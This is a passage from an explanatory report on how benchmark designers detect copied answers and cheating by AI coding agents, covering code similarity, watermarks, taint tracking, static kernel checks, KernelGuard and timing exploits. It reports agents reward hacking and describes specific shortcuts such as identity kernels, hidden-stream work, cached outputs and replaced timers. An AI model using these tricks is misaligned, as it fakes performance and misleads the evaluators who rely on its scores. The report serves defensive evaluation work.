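That answer is less certain than it looks because GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by about a quarter. The same proportional drop here would have been four or five tasks, which is too few to distinguish from chance. The small rise in the number of actions is better evidence because it does not depend on how many tasks the model solved.

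Yang and colleagues' matched controls compare tasks from the same project, so general familiarity with Django largely cancels out. Chen and colleagues' result includes the effect of removing that familiarity, so it can be real even if the models remember no reference solutions. Knowing Django is useful to someone who wants help with Django, but a score that depends on it overstates how well the model would do on a private codebase.

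### Comparing the submission with the answer

If an agent could access an answer, the next step is to determine whether its code came from that answer. The obvious method is to look for identical text. Comparing two patch files directly fails because each contains information about its own format, so the SWE-bench team (2025) removed comments and other incidental differences, then checked whether the reference solution appeared word for word in an agent's patch. They considered a leaderboard entry suspicious if a high percentage of its patches matched. This standard is sensible because a single match could easily be a coincidence.

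*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), by Alibaba, applies the idea to whole programs. The agent can operate a running application and has to build its own version, without access to the original source code on four of the five platforms. To check whether models had memorized that source code, the researchers removed comments, standard interface code and common syntax from both programs. They then matched identical lines one to one and computed

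overlap = matching lines ÷ lines in the original program.

The median overlap ranged from 0.014% on Ubuntu to 0.088% on Windows, and the highest for any program was 3.2%. The matches in the highest-scoring programs were short fragments, such as declarations and calls to standard functions.

These figures look small partly because they measure overlap as a share of the original program's length. The agents' programs were usually much shorter than the originals, with a median of about 17% of their length, so even an agent that copied every line it submitted would typically score only about 17%. Measured against the agents' own code, the median overlap on Windows would be roughly half a percent. That is still very low, so the conclusion that the models did not reproduce large parts of the originals holds.

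Exact matching is easy to defeat, even by accident. For example, a line that stops a login function early if the username or password is missing no longer matches once the agent renames `username` to `user`. The line still matches if the agent moves it elsewhere, but not if the agent splits its condition in two. Translating the code into another programming language removes almost every match. *RECREATIONWORLD* acknowledges that its test would miss memorized code with new names or a different control flow.

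Structural methods compare the syntax of programs instead of their text. They parse each program into a tree, in which the login check is a condition with two parts and an early exit. Renaming the variables doesn't change the shape of the tree, but splitting the condition into two checks does, and translating the code into another language may too. Embedding models can match all these versions because they do the same thing, but for the same reason they can also match a login check that someone else wrote independently.

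Some measures combine several of these signals. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing security flaws, scores each patch for its similarity to the developer's fix in both the changed code and its surroundings. On an older benchmark, SEC-bench, this score flagged 22.0% to 27.7% of patches from three model families as memorized. On *PatchBench*'s own tasks, it flagged at most 1.4%, and about 40% of the patches changed completely different places from the developer's fix. The difference suggests that models have memorized fixes from SEC-bench, but the two benchmarks' tasks are not matched, and SEC-bench would also produce more similar patches if its fixes were shorter or more predictable.

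### When an agent rewrites the whole program

*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well similarity methods work after an AI agent has deliberately rebuilt a program. The researchers started with 282 real repositories. For each rewrite, an agent studied the source and wrote tests and a description of what every part did. The system then hid the source code, and the agent built a new program from a reorganized version of the description, sometimes in another language. The researchers kept only rewrites that passed the tests.

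The detection methods had two tasks. The first was to distinguish related pairs of repositories from pairs that served the same purpose but had independent origins. The measure for the first task is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen independent one. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The second task was to pick the true source of a rewrite from 20 candidates, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

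Picking the most similar candidate is not enough to establish a source, because one of the 20 will always be the most similar. Hu and colleagues therefore added a threshold for each source *s*:

threshold(*s*) = the highest similarity between *s* and any independent repository in the same field.

A method accepts a connection only if the similarity exceeds this threshold. The table gives the results for the eight methods that could handle every repository.

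| Method | AUROC | Related pairs accepted | Independent pairs accepted | True source ranked first | Ranked first and accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word frequencies (TF–IDF) | 0.493 | 4.4% | 0.7% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Five-character sequences | 0.412 | 0.9% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Statistical profile | 0.490 | 1.4% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shared vocabulary (Jaccard) | 0.288 | 3.2% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
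| Syntax trees | 0.558 | 12.4% | 12.8% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| CodeBERT embeddings | 0.583 | 7.4% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| GraphCodeBERT embeddings | 0.591 | 10.4% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% |
| UniXcoder embeddings | 0.661 | 2.3% | 0.4% | 22.0% | 1.0% |

Text-based methods did not reliably identify a solution's origin. Comparing shared vocabulary gave an AUROC far below 0.5, meaning it usually rated independent programs as more similar than real rewrites. Comparing syntax trees accepted independent pairs as often as related ones. UniXcoder ranked the true source first in 22% of cases, well above chance, but in almost all of them the similarity was no greater than an independent program might show.

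Hu and colleagues also tried five specialized tools for finding duplicated code. The best, StoneDetector, reached an AUROC of 0.632 but works only on Java. The five tools could process only 60 to 368 of the 1,128 pairs, so their results are not comparable with those in the table.

Translation makes detection harder, but detection is also unreliable without it. When both programs were in Java, UniXcoder's AUROC rose to 0.834, yet it accepted only 9% of the related pairs. GraphCodeBERT accepted 50% of them but also 24% of the independent pairs, so an evaluator who used it to accuse agents of copying would make many false accusations.

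The methods can also identify a wrong source when the true one is not among the candidates. In 20 trials with the true source removed, CodeBERT still identified one of the remaining repositories as the source five times, and UniXcoder did so twice.

This test is unusually hard because the rebuilding agent could no longer see the source code, so its rewrites resemble what an engineer would write from a detailed specification. An agent that pastes in a fix and changes a few names keeps much more of the original text. However, a typical fix is far shorter than a repository, which leaves less to compare.

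### Planting a mark

The author of a solution can make copying easier to prove by planting a mark, an arbitrary choice that an independent programmer would be unlikely to repeat. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested marks in the prompts and tool code of AI agents. In its scenario, a plagiarist obtains a leaked agent and runs it through an automatic improver, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the code and the system keeps versions that perform better. The rewriting may destroy the mark even though the model isn't given any information about it.

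One mark of origin is the order of entries in a table that tells an agent where to look for objects in a household game. For example, an apple is about as likely to be on a side table as in a fridge, so a secret key can determine the order of those two entries with no measurable effect on success. Deleting the whole table would make the agent worse, which gives the improver a reason to keep it. The owner can use the suspected copy as an ordinary customer, watch the order in which it searches, and check whether the secret key matches that order better than almost all of 199 other keys do.

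The improver had rewritten the marked file at least once in 76 copies, and the test detected the mark in 62 of them. It gave one false alarm in 1,400 tests on programs that had never carried the mark. By comparison, a published watermark for text survived in none of 12 copies.

Whether the mark survived depended mostly on which model rewrote the code. With one improver, the mark lasted in 34 of 35 copies rewritten by Qwen3.6 and in none of the six rewritten by gpt-oss-120b. Instead of reproducing the rest of the table, gpt-oss-120b tended to write a note that it was unchanged, and the improver saved the note in place of the table.

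Renaming can't hide this mark, because the owner reads it from the agent's behavior. A translation that kept the order should also preserve it, though Li and colleagues did not test this. Restructuring is the main threat. When the plagiarist asked for more general code, the key disappeared in 75% to 100% of rewrites. Anyone who knows how the scheme works can also shuffle the tied entries with no measurable downside.

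A benchmark designer could try putting a similar mark in reference solutions, though this study did not. This would work best for long solutions with many arbitrary choices. A two-line fix has almost none, and the developers who wrote the fixes in SWE-bench were not trying to mark them.

### Following the information through a run

Information-flow tracking starts from what the agent read rather than what it submitted. In ordinary software, a tracker labels data from a chosen source and follows the label whenever the program copies the data or computes with it. Security engineers use this to check whether untrusted input can reach a sensitive operation, called a sink. For a coding benchmark, the source could be a file containing the reference solution, and the sink would be the submission.

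Language models make the origin of content hard to trace because they can restate a text in new words. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a web page contains instructions for an agent to include a confidential patient note in a report, but to rewrite it in polished language. No exact phrase from the note survives, so a tracker that searches for matching text finds nothing.

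The NeuroTaint system works from the log of a finished agent run. It builds a graph of where each piece of information entered and moved, including anything the agent stored and retrieved in a later session. For each sensitive action, it compares the content with earlier sources by both wording and meaning. If it finds no similarity, it removes or changes the suspected source and estimates whether the agent would still have taken the action. This covers cases where a source influenced a decision without contributing any text.

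In 400 test scenarios, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier system.

Cai and colleagues tested security attacks, not copied benchmark answers. Copied answers may be harder to trace, because a reference solution helps an agent do what it was already trying to do, while a malicious instruction usually makes it do something it otherwise would not. Comparison by meaning should still detect a copy after renaming and some restructuring or translation, but an honest fix for the same bug also has the same meaning and could be mistaken for a copy. Removing the source is more informative in principle, because it could also reveal when an agent used the reference solution only to learn which file contains the bug and then wrote its own code. No analysis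 of a log can trace a solution that the model learned in training.

### What logs and hashes prove

Access logs and file hashes give firmer evidence, but about narrower facts. An access log records which files a process opened or which web addresses it requested, and when. If the log also contains the response, it can prove that the agent received the text of the reference solution before writing its patch, but not that the agent used it.

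Some logs don't even establish that an agent gained access. *RECREATIONWORLD* counts the commands an agent used to try to reach the internet, protected folders or the original application's files, whether they succeeded, failed or were blocked. An agent with a high count may therefore never have seen anything it shouldn't have.

The absence of a record is useful evidence only if the log covers every way the agent could have obtained the solution. A log of web requests does not show whether the agent read a second copy of the code on the disk, and a log of the agent's commands may miss files that a program opened for the agent.

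A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a file's contents. With a modern hash function, two files with the same hash are, for all practical purposes, identical. Evaluators can compare hashes to prove that a file in the container was the reference solution, or that nobody has altered a submission since the run ended. But changing a single space changes the hash, so a mismatch with the reference solution doesn't show that a submission was written independently. Even a match doesn't show how the two files came to have the same contents.

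### When two programmers write the same fix

One of OpenAI's examples shows why identical code may be weak evidence of a solution's origin. Django accepted usernames ending with a line break because the pattern that checks them used `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The reference solution replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the string. Many Python programmers would make exactly that change without having seen the reference solution.

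When Gemini produced this fix from an identification number, it was recalling the fix, because the number says nothing about line breaks. If an agent submitted the same fix after reading the issue, the match would reveal almost nothing. The value of a match depends on how likely an honest solver is to produce it:

odds of copying after the match = odds before × P(match if copied) ÷ P(match if independent).

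Suppose one run in ten copies the answer, so the odds of copying are 1 to 9, and copied code matches the reference solution 90% of the time. If the fix is short and 60% of honest solvers would write the same code, a match multiplies the odds of copying by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability only from 10% to about 14%. If the fix is long and unusual, and one honest solver in a thousand would write it, a match multiplies the odds by 900 and raises the probability to about 99%.

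A similarity score doesn't provide either of the two probabilities in that ratio. Evaluators can estimate the chance that an honest solution would match by collecting independent solutions to the same task, much as Hu and colleagues used independent repositories to set their thresholds. This is difficult for public bugs because any recent model asked for a solution may have seen the fix.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an auditor based on Claude that gives each patch a probability of memorization between 0 and 1. The auditor gives weight to code and distinctive comments that match word for word, and discounts similarities that any competent solver would produce. A separate rule checks only for identical comments. These are useful evidence because comments don't affect whether a program works, so two programmers solving the same task have little reason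 to word them identically.

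## What can static rules catch, and what do they miss?

Many benchmarks restrict how an agent may solve a task, and a reviewer can check a submission's code for violations without knowing where the code came from. Kernel benchmarks are the main example. In KernelBench, one of the best known, the agent has to speed up 250 programs written with PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning. PyTorch already has well-tuned kernels for most of the operations in these programs, so an agent can call those and get the right answer at about the original speed without writing a kernel.

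Designers therefore often require a custom kernel in a named language, such as CUDA (NVIDIA's language for graphics chips) or Triton (a simpler one based on Python). Tests of the output can't enforce this, because a submission that calls PyTorch instead will also return the correct answer.

### Six ways to skip the work

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained GPT-5 to write Triton kernels with reinforcement learning. They describe six types of submission that avoid the task:

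1. The submission calls the baseline, meaning PyTorch's own version of the operation.
2. PyTorch does the work, and an "identity kernel" copies the result unchanged.
3. The custom kernel has no effect, for example because it adds zero to every number.
4. The custom kernel runs, but the program ignores its output.
5. The submission defines a kernel and never calls it.
6. The program chooses between a custom kernel and PyTorch, but the condition always selects PyTorch. Tehrani and colleagues call this "ghost optimization".

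Tehrani and colleagues' reward formula gives a correct kernel about half the maximum reward if it only matches the speed of PyTorch's compiler. A model that wraps PyTorch convincingly could therefore get much of the reward in training without learning to write kernels.

Some tasks let an agent skip the work. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) excluded three KernelBench tasks because the correct output was always zero or too close to zero for the tests to distinguish the two. One of these tasks reduces each row to a single number and then subtracts the row's average, which is that same number, so a kernel that simply returns zeros passes.

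They excluded eight more tasks because algebra removes most of the calculation. In one, the program multiplies by a large matrix and adds up the results, but adding up the matrix first gives the same answer with a much smaller multiplication. This is a legitimate optimization, but the score would mostly measure whether the agent spotted it. The remedy in both cases is to change the tasks, since the code breaks no rule.

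### Text, trees and reachability

The simplest static rules search the code for patterns of characters. KernelBench added a checker of this kind in January 2026. *Static Kernel Code Checker* (simonguozirui, 2025) looks for calls to PyTorch operations, error handling that falls back on PyTorch if the custom kernel fails, and missing code in the required language. Some of its patterns are based on tricks models used in earlier training projects. A match with any pattern can count as an error, which invalidates the submission, or as a warning.

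By default, the checker only warns about calls to PyTorch operations, because designers have different goals. Someone who needs the fastest possible program would replace the slow operations and keep PyTorch's good kernels for the rest, while someone testing a model's skill may require it to replace everything. One reviewer of the checker pointed out that this requirement could make the benchmark's most difficult tasks, which are complete neural networks, too hard.

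Matching text patterns is fast enough for scanning large collections of existing kernels, which is one reason simonguozirui chose it. Another reviewer preferred to inspect the program's structure, or to replace the forbidden PyTorch functions with versions that raise an error when called. The checker is still optional, and according to its documentation, the list of patterns is incomplete and no substitute for run-time checks.

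A single text rule can be very weak. AutoTriton, an earlier kernel-writing model, received no reward for code without `@triton.jit`, the marker that turns a Python function into a Triton kernel. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the released model and found that about 10% of its code for KernelBench's easiest level still contained hacks, such as a kernel that the program never called.

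Parsing the code into a syntax tree removes some of this weakness, because the checker can then tell a function call from a comment that mentions the function. *CodeChecker*, a tool that screens generated kernels before testing, rejects a Triton submission that defines no kernel or never launches one. It also restricts PyTorch operations with two lists. The submission's main function may never call operations on the hard list, and may call those on the soft list only if the program also launches a kernel.

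The soft list exists because legitimate programs prepare data with some PyTorch operations, such as layer normalization, which rescales the numbers passing through a neural network. But if the task is to write a layer normalization kernel, an agent could call PyTorch's version and launch an identity kernel, and both lists would allow it. Moving the operation to the hard list would stop this but also reject the legitimate programs that use it.

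Reachability analysis checks whether the program can reach the custom kernel from its starting point. In the version by Tehrani and colleagues, the checker starts with the class the grader runs and collects every name in it. It then opens each function or class with one of those names and collects the names in those, until it finds nothing new. The submission passes if the names include at least one kernel. This catches a kernel whose only launch is in a helper function the program never uses.

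However, a reachable kernel doesn't necessarily affect the output. To confirm that it does, a checker would have to trace data from the kernel to the value the program returns. This trace would expose a kernel whose output is unused, but an identity kernel, which returns its input unchanged, would still pass because the answer flows through it. Tehrani and colleagues send submissions that pass the reachability check to an LLM judge, which looks for known types of hack and can also report unfamiliar ones.

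### Eleven invented submissions

Suppose a task asks for a Triton kernel that multiplies two matrices, and its rules forbid PyTorch's own function for this, `torch.matmul`. An evaluator considers five rules:

- **Marker:** the text must contain `@triton.jit`.
- **Launch:** the syntax tree must contain a launch of a kernel by name.
- **Reach:** a chain of names through functions and classes must lead from the starting point to a kernel.
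- **Text ban:** the characters `torch.matmul` must not appear anywhere.
- **Tree ban:** no part of the program may call `torch.matmul`.

The first eight submissions in the table are shortcuts that get their answer from `torch.matmul`. The last three are honest.

| Submission | Marker | Launch | Reach | Text ban | Tree ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the baseline, has no kernel | caught | caught | caught | caught | caught |
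| Kernel never called | missed | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| Kernel launched only in an unused helper function | missed | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| Identity kernel | missed | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Kernel that adds zero | missed | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Kernel with unused output | missed | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Kernel in a branch that never runs | missed | missed | missed | caught | caught |
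| Identity kernel, with the name `torch.matmul` assembled at run time | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Honest, with a comment that mentions `torch.matmul` | accepted | accepted | accepted | false alarm | accepted |
| Honest, with a self-test that calls `torch.matmul` | accepted | accepted | accepted | false alarm | false alarm |
| Honest, picks its kernel from a lookup table | accepted | false alarm | false alarm | accepted | accepted |
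| **Shortcuts caught, of 8** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **7** | **7** |
| **False alarms, of 3** | **0** | **1** | **1** | **2** | **1** |

The bans do best here because seven of the eight shortcuts call PyTorch's function by its usual name. An agent could avoid both bans with `torch.mm`, which also multiplies matrices, or with Python's `@` operator. The bans also can't be used on tasks that allow PyTorch to do part of the work. Without the bans, the evaluator would catch at most three of the eight shortcuts.

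All five rules together would still catch only seven shortcuts and would reject every honest submission. The evaluator could fix the false alarms one at a time, for instance by applying the tree ban only to code reachable from the starting point. But each fix complicates the checker, and an exception for lookup tables or self-tests may give an agent another place to hide a call.

### Where reading the code is not enough

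The hardest shortcut to catch in the table builds the name of a forbidden function while the program runs. A checker could ban the Python features that make this possible, and the syntax-tree scan in *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) blocks some of them. But legitimate programs use the same features, for example to select a kernel for the input's number format. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) instead uses an LLM judge to check the code for disguised tricks before running it.

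A submission can also contain a precompiled binary (machine code) stored as a long string, which the program saves as a file and loads. A static checker may notice that the program loads something, but the source code doesn't show what the binary does. Banning long strings would also block honest submissions, because Python programs often store the source code of CUDA kernels the same way. In a kernel-writing contest, the investment firm Paradigm forbids precompiled binaries. This is reasonable because an honest entrant can supply the source, but someone still has to find the binaries.

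Improving the rules can't remove every error. Some properties of a program depend only on which outputs it gives for which inputs, such as whether a submission multiplies matrices correctly for all inputs. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

No checker can correctly determine, for every submission, whether it ever launches its kernel. Rice's theorem does not strictly apply, because this is a question about how a program works, but a similar argument does. For any program *P*, someone could write a submission that runs *P* first and launches a kernel only after *P* finishes. A perfect checker's answer would then show whether *P* ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this for every program.

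This result rules out only a checker that is right about all possible programs. A practical checker can be right about most of the code that agents write. It can also avoid all misses by rejecting any code it can't analyze, but this causes more false alarms.

*LARK* (2026) takes this approach to correctness, rejecting a kernel unless an agent supplies a proof that the kernel computes the same result as the task's PyTorch program, always finishes and does not crash. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checks the proof. The task fixes the statement to prove before anyone sees the kernel, so an agent's mistake can only lead to a rejection. *LARK* also rejects a correct kernel if the agent can't find a proof. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real chips round their results.

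### Confirming that the kernel ran

An evaluator can avoid the theoretical problem by checking only whether the kernel ran in this test. Liu and colleagues modified the part of Triton that starts kernels so that it records each kernel it starts. They added the check after a submission exploited PyTorch's separate training and evaluation modes. The submission contained a kernel but skipped the real calculation in training mode, the default. Their environment now runs each submission in both modes and marks it incorrect if no Triton kernel runs in either.

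On the invented set, this check would catch four of the eight shortcuts: the plain call to PyTorch, the kernel that is never called, the one in the unused helper function and the one in the branch that never runs. It would miss the other four, because the two identity kernels, the kernel that adds zero and the one with unused output all execute. It would accept all three honest submissions, including the one with the lookup table.

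Zang and colleagues go further and test whether the kernel contributes to the answer. Their grader runs the submission normally, then replaces the kernel with one that does nothing and runs it again. If the output stays the same, the kernel was not needed. This test can catch a kernel whose output is unused, but it would usually miss an identity kernel, because removing the copying step changes the output. A legitimate kernel could also fail if the second run reused memory that still held the first run's answer, so the grader has to clear that memory between runs.

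In one submission, the agent defined a kernel for the margin ranking loss but got the answer from PyTorch. Both the syntax-tree scan and the replacement test caught this. Another submission, for the Huber loss, calculated the individual values in a custom kernel and left the final averaging to PyTorch. The replacement test can't detect this because the custom kernel does contribute, but the scan found the PyTorch call. Whether this partial use of PyTorch counts as a shortcut depends on the benchmark's rules. Zang and colleagues require a complete replacement, while KernelBench's default settings would give only a warning.

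Zang and colleagues' checks stopped 13 submissions when six models had one attempt at each task, and 30 when they had up to five. These were about 4% and 6% of the kernels that had passed the numerical tests. Of the 30, 29 were for tasks taken from PyTorch's own operations, where the forbidden function is easiest to call.

Another method compares the names of the kernels that ran with those in known libraries. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) flags a submission if every kernel recorded during the run belongs to a library. A submission can avoid this flag by running a single custom kernel, even one that does almost nothing.

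Liu and colleagues call a submission "lazy optimization" if it uses a custom kernel for some minor step and leaves the rest to PyTorch. AutoTriton was at least as fast as PyTorch on 30.6% of KernelBench's second-level tasks, but at least 1.2 times as fast on only 9.2%. A reviewer of KernelBench's checker suggested measuring whether the custom kernel accounts for most of the run time. This would catch many trivial kernels, but it could also penalize an excellent kernel that makes its own part so fast that the remaining PyTorch steps take up most of the run time.

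### A contract instead of a list of tricks

*CANN BENCH* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, starts from a written contract that states what a submission must do. A submission may not pass the calculation to PyTorch, to a ready-made Ascend kernel for the same operation or to the CPU. The contract also forbids stored outputs, objects that only appear to contain a result, and interference with the timer.

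The grader enforces these rules while the program runs. It gives credit for speed only if it can attribute the work to the submitted kernel. This requirement is stricter than Liu and colleagues' check, which any executed kernel satisfies.

Compilation is worth 20 points out of 100, correct output 30 and speed 50. Under this formula, a correct submission whose work the grader can't attribute could still earn 50 points if no other check rejects it. A legitimate kernel that matches the speed of Huawei's own version earns 75. The 25-point difference discourages delegation, but a submission that delegates can still get partial credit.

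Contracts also let an evaluator reject a new method of delegation that no list of tricks describes. Enforcement remains imperfect. Gao and colleagues leave precompiled binaries to manual review, and they restrict programs that use several streams (separate queues of work on the chip) because their tools can't reliably observe every stream. They can configure dedicated grading machines so that a submission can't quietly use the installed, ready-made Ascend kernels. They do not report how many shortcuts the contract has stopped or how many honest submissions it has blocked.

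Tam and colleagues give their agents a similar set of integrity rules in the prompt. One rule allows a kernel to rely on the declared size and format of the input, but not on particular values, memory addresses or the number of times the grader has called it. The researchers treat these rules as guidance and use other controls for enforcement. Before a kernel is compiled, a syntax-tree check rejects code that contains no CUDA kernel, delegates every operation, alters the timer or the inputs, or starts background work that the timer might miss.

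### KernelGuard

In the largest reported test of these methods, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues studied three public contests to write fast kernels for AMD chips (*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*). People and coding agents both competed on KernelBot, a platform whose grading code is public. Some entries manipulated the timer or had physically impossible run times.

KernelGuard has three layers. Experts wrote an initial set of static rules. A second layer compares each run time with a physical floor, the least time in which the chip could do the work:

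floor = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second).

For example, multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns by the standard method takes about 137 billion operations. A chip that can do 100 trillion operations per second needs at least 1.37 milliseconds. If each number takes two bytes, reading the two matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which takes only 0.05 milliseconds at 2 trillion bytes per second, so the minimum is still 1.37 milliseconds. An entry timed at 0.2 milliseconds almost certainly did not do the intended calculation.

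Baslak and colleagues set their floors conservatively, which reduces the risk of rejecting an honest entry that uses a better algorithm. The floors can't detect a shortcut with a plausible run time, such as calling PyTorch's own kernel and then an identity kernel.

KernelGuard's last layer is an LLM judge that can use tools and actively looks for hacks. KernelGuard turns each of the judge's high-confidence findings into a new static rule, which takes much less compute to run than the judge, returns the same result every time and can be inspected. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a survey of kernel-writing systems, lists another system, CAKE, whose rules also came from failures.

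A new rule catches only the forms of a trick that it describes. If it bans one spelling of a call, an agent may find another, as with `torch.mm` in the invented example. Tehrani and colleagues' evaluation tool gives the model the reason it flagged a hack and a way to avoid the problem, and *CodeChecker* also returns its errors for the next attempt. This feedback helps an agent correct honest mistakes, but it could also help an agent that is trying to cheat find out more quickly what a rule misses.

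Over 32 days, the contests received 182,798 submissions. The share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% before KernelGuard (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% afterwards (152 of 40,998).

### What the before-and-after comparison shows

These samples are so large that chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall. The harder problem is that neither count can include hacks that nobody detected. If detection produces no false alarms, then

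observed rate = true rate × share of hacks detected.

The detected rate of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% to 0.37%, but the true rate may not have fallen as much, or may have fallen more. A constant true rate of 4% would produce the same fall if the share of hacks detected dropped from 86% to 9%. That would require agents to switch almost entirely to tricks that KernelGuard could not recognize. If the new rules instead raised the share detected from 50% to 90%, the true rate fell from 6.9% to 0.41%, a 17-fold reduction.

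A real fall in the known hacks seems more likely than a large drop in detection, because KernelGuard added rules against those hacks. But the rules also give agents a reason to look for tricks KernelGuard doesn't detect, so the true rate of hacking probably fell less than the rate of known hacks.

The comparison has no control group either. Participants may have left, changed their agents or moved on to other tasks during the 32 days. The submissions are not independent. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* found that once an agent gamed one attempt, its later attempts tended to reuse the exploit. A few prolific agents could therefore account for many of the 4,889 hacks, and the rate would fall sharply if they stopped competing. Counting the agents that hacked, as well as their submissions, would show whether this happened.

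Evaluators can estimate the number of missed hacks by thoroughly reviewing a random sample of accepted submissions. If reviewers examine *n* submissions and find no hacks, the upper end of the 95% interval for the true rate is about 3/*n*. With 300 clean submissions, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it was below 0.37% would take about 810 clean submissions. The reviewers would also have to be able to recognize hacks that KernelGuard missed.

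*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) corrected the PyTorch baseline and added hidden tests, then had two language models read the submitted kernels. This audit found six more confirmed hacks.

A fall in hacking also doesn't show how many honest submissions a control rejects. A rule that blocked every unusual kernel would reduce accepted hacks but make the contest useless for finding new ideas. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, cites a project in which hardening the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing the agents' success rate on the tasks.

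## How do cached outputs and altered timing create false speedups?

A submission can follow every rule about its code, including a ban on library calls, and still get credit for speed it doesn't have, because the score also depends on a clock that often runs in the same program as the submission. *SOL-ExecBench*, NVIDIA's set of 235 kernel tasks taken from recent AI models, gives an idea of how often agents exploit this. NVIDIA's checks rejected 589 (14.5%) of the submissions from its own optimizing agents.

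The designers sort the shortcuts into three families: hiding work from the timer, reusing stored results, and changing the timer or the numerical precision. The counts include only the shortcuts that the checks caught.

| Shortcut | Family | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lower numerical precision | Changed environment | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced timing functions | Changed environment | 134 | 3.3% |
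| Work on a hidden stream | Concurrent work | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reuse of a stored output | Stored results | 67 | 1.6% |
| Rarer types | Various | 29 | 0.7% |

Gao and colleagues defend against the same families on Huawei's chips, so the problem isn't specific to NVIDIA's hardware.

### How a grader times a kernel

A graphics chip works separately from the computer's main processor. The main program puts a kernel in a stream, or queue, and moves on without waiting for the result. A clock on the main processor could therefore stop before the kernel had even started. To avoid this, graders put markers called events in the stream itself:

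1. The grader runs the kernel a few times without timing it. This warm-up lets the chip's clock frequency settle and gets one-time costs out of the way.
2. It places a start event, the kernel and an end event in the stream. The chip records the time when it reaches each event.
3. The grader waits until the chip has reached the end event, then subtracts the first time from the second.
4. It repeats the measurement and averages the results.

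*SOL-ExecBench* locks the chip's frequency and runs three trials, each with 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs. Before every timed run, it clears the L2 cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, by writing zeros to a 256-megabyte block. Otherwise the inputs might still be in the cache from the previous run, and the kernel would look faster than it is on new data.

Even an untampered measurement can mislead if the task is too small. Starting a kernel takes a fixed amount of time, which could hide the difference between a good kernel and a bad one when the task itself is very short. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that dozens of the benchmark's tasks ran for only microseconds on NVIDIA's H100 chip. The lab resized the tasks in the first two levels to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The task for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, went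 from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

### Work that escapes the timer

A chip can run several streams at once, and a timing event in one stream doesn't wait for work in another. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan et al., 2026) describes how a submission can exploit this by starting the real calculation on a second stream and returning immediately. The timed stream is almost empty, so the grader measures little more than the time it takes to start a kernel. By the time the grader compares the output with the reference, the second stream has finished and the answer is correct.

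Agents in *SOL-ExecBench* also moved work to background threads of the main program. A more complicated case involved a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of GPU operations so that a program can replay them with less overhead. The kernel ran during the recording and wrote the correct answer to the output memory. But it ran on a different stream from the one the program was recording, so the recording was empty. The timed replays did nothing, and the correct answer was still in memory from the first run. A programmer could produce the same false speedup by accident.

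The harness counts the program's threads, forbids additional streams and adds steps that make the timer wait for all work on the chip.

### Results stored from an earlier run

A submission has to recognize a repeated input before it can return a stored result, as in the sorting example. It can do this by checking the input's memory address, which is much quicker than reading the data. *SOL-ExecBench* therefore copies the inputs and shifts their addresses by 256 bytes before each timed run.

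But a copy still contains the same values, so a submission could compare those instead, which takes longer but may still be far quicker than the calculation. Only new values reliably remove the advantage, and the grader must then compute a new reference output for each set it checks. Clearing the L2 cache doesn't help, because it removes data cached by the hardware but leaves results the program saved in ordinary memory.

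Shao and colleagues built a test case in which the benchmark used the same inputs for the warm-up and the timed runs. An agent filled a cache during the warm-up, so the timed runs measured a lookup of about 0.009 milliseconds instead of the algorithm. The submission looks ordinary until someone compares it with how the benchmark measures time.

Correctness tests can miss cached outputs. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes a kernel that returned cached outputs after the first iteration and still passed every check. The agent had been able to read the project's entire codebase. In response, the researchers added a rule against caching by input or reusing memory between runs to every agent's first prompt.

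Some submissions to *SOL-ExecBench* stopped calculating after the first successful test. Others returned an object that looked like a result but did the calculation only when the grader compared it with the reference, after timing had ended. The harness now runs several correctness tests with random inputs and accepts only PyTorch's standard array type. A grader could also check the outputs of the timed runs, because a correct answer in a separate test doesn't prove that the timed runs did the calculation.

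### Answers left in memory

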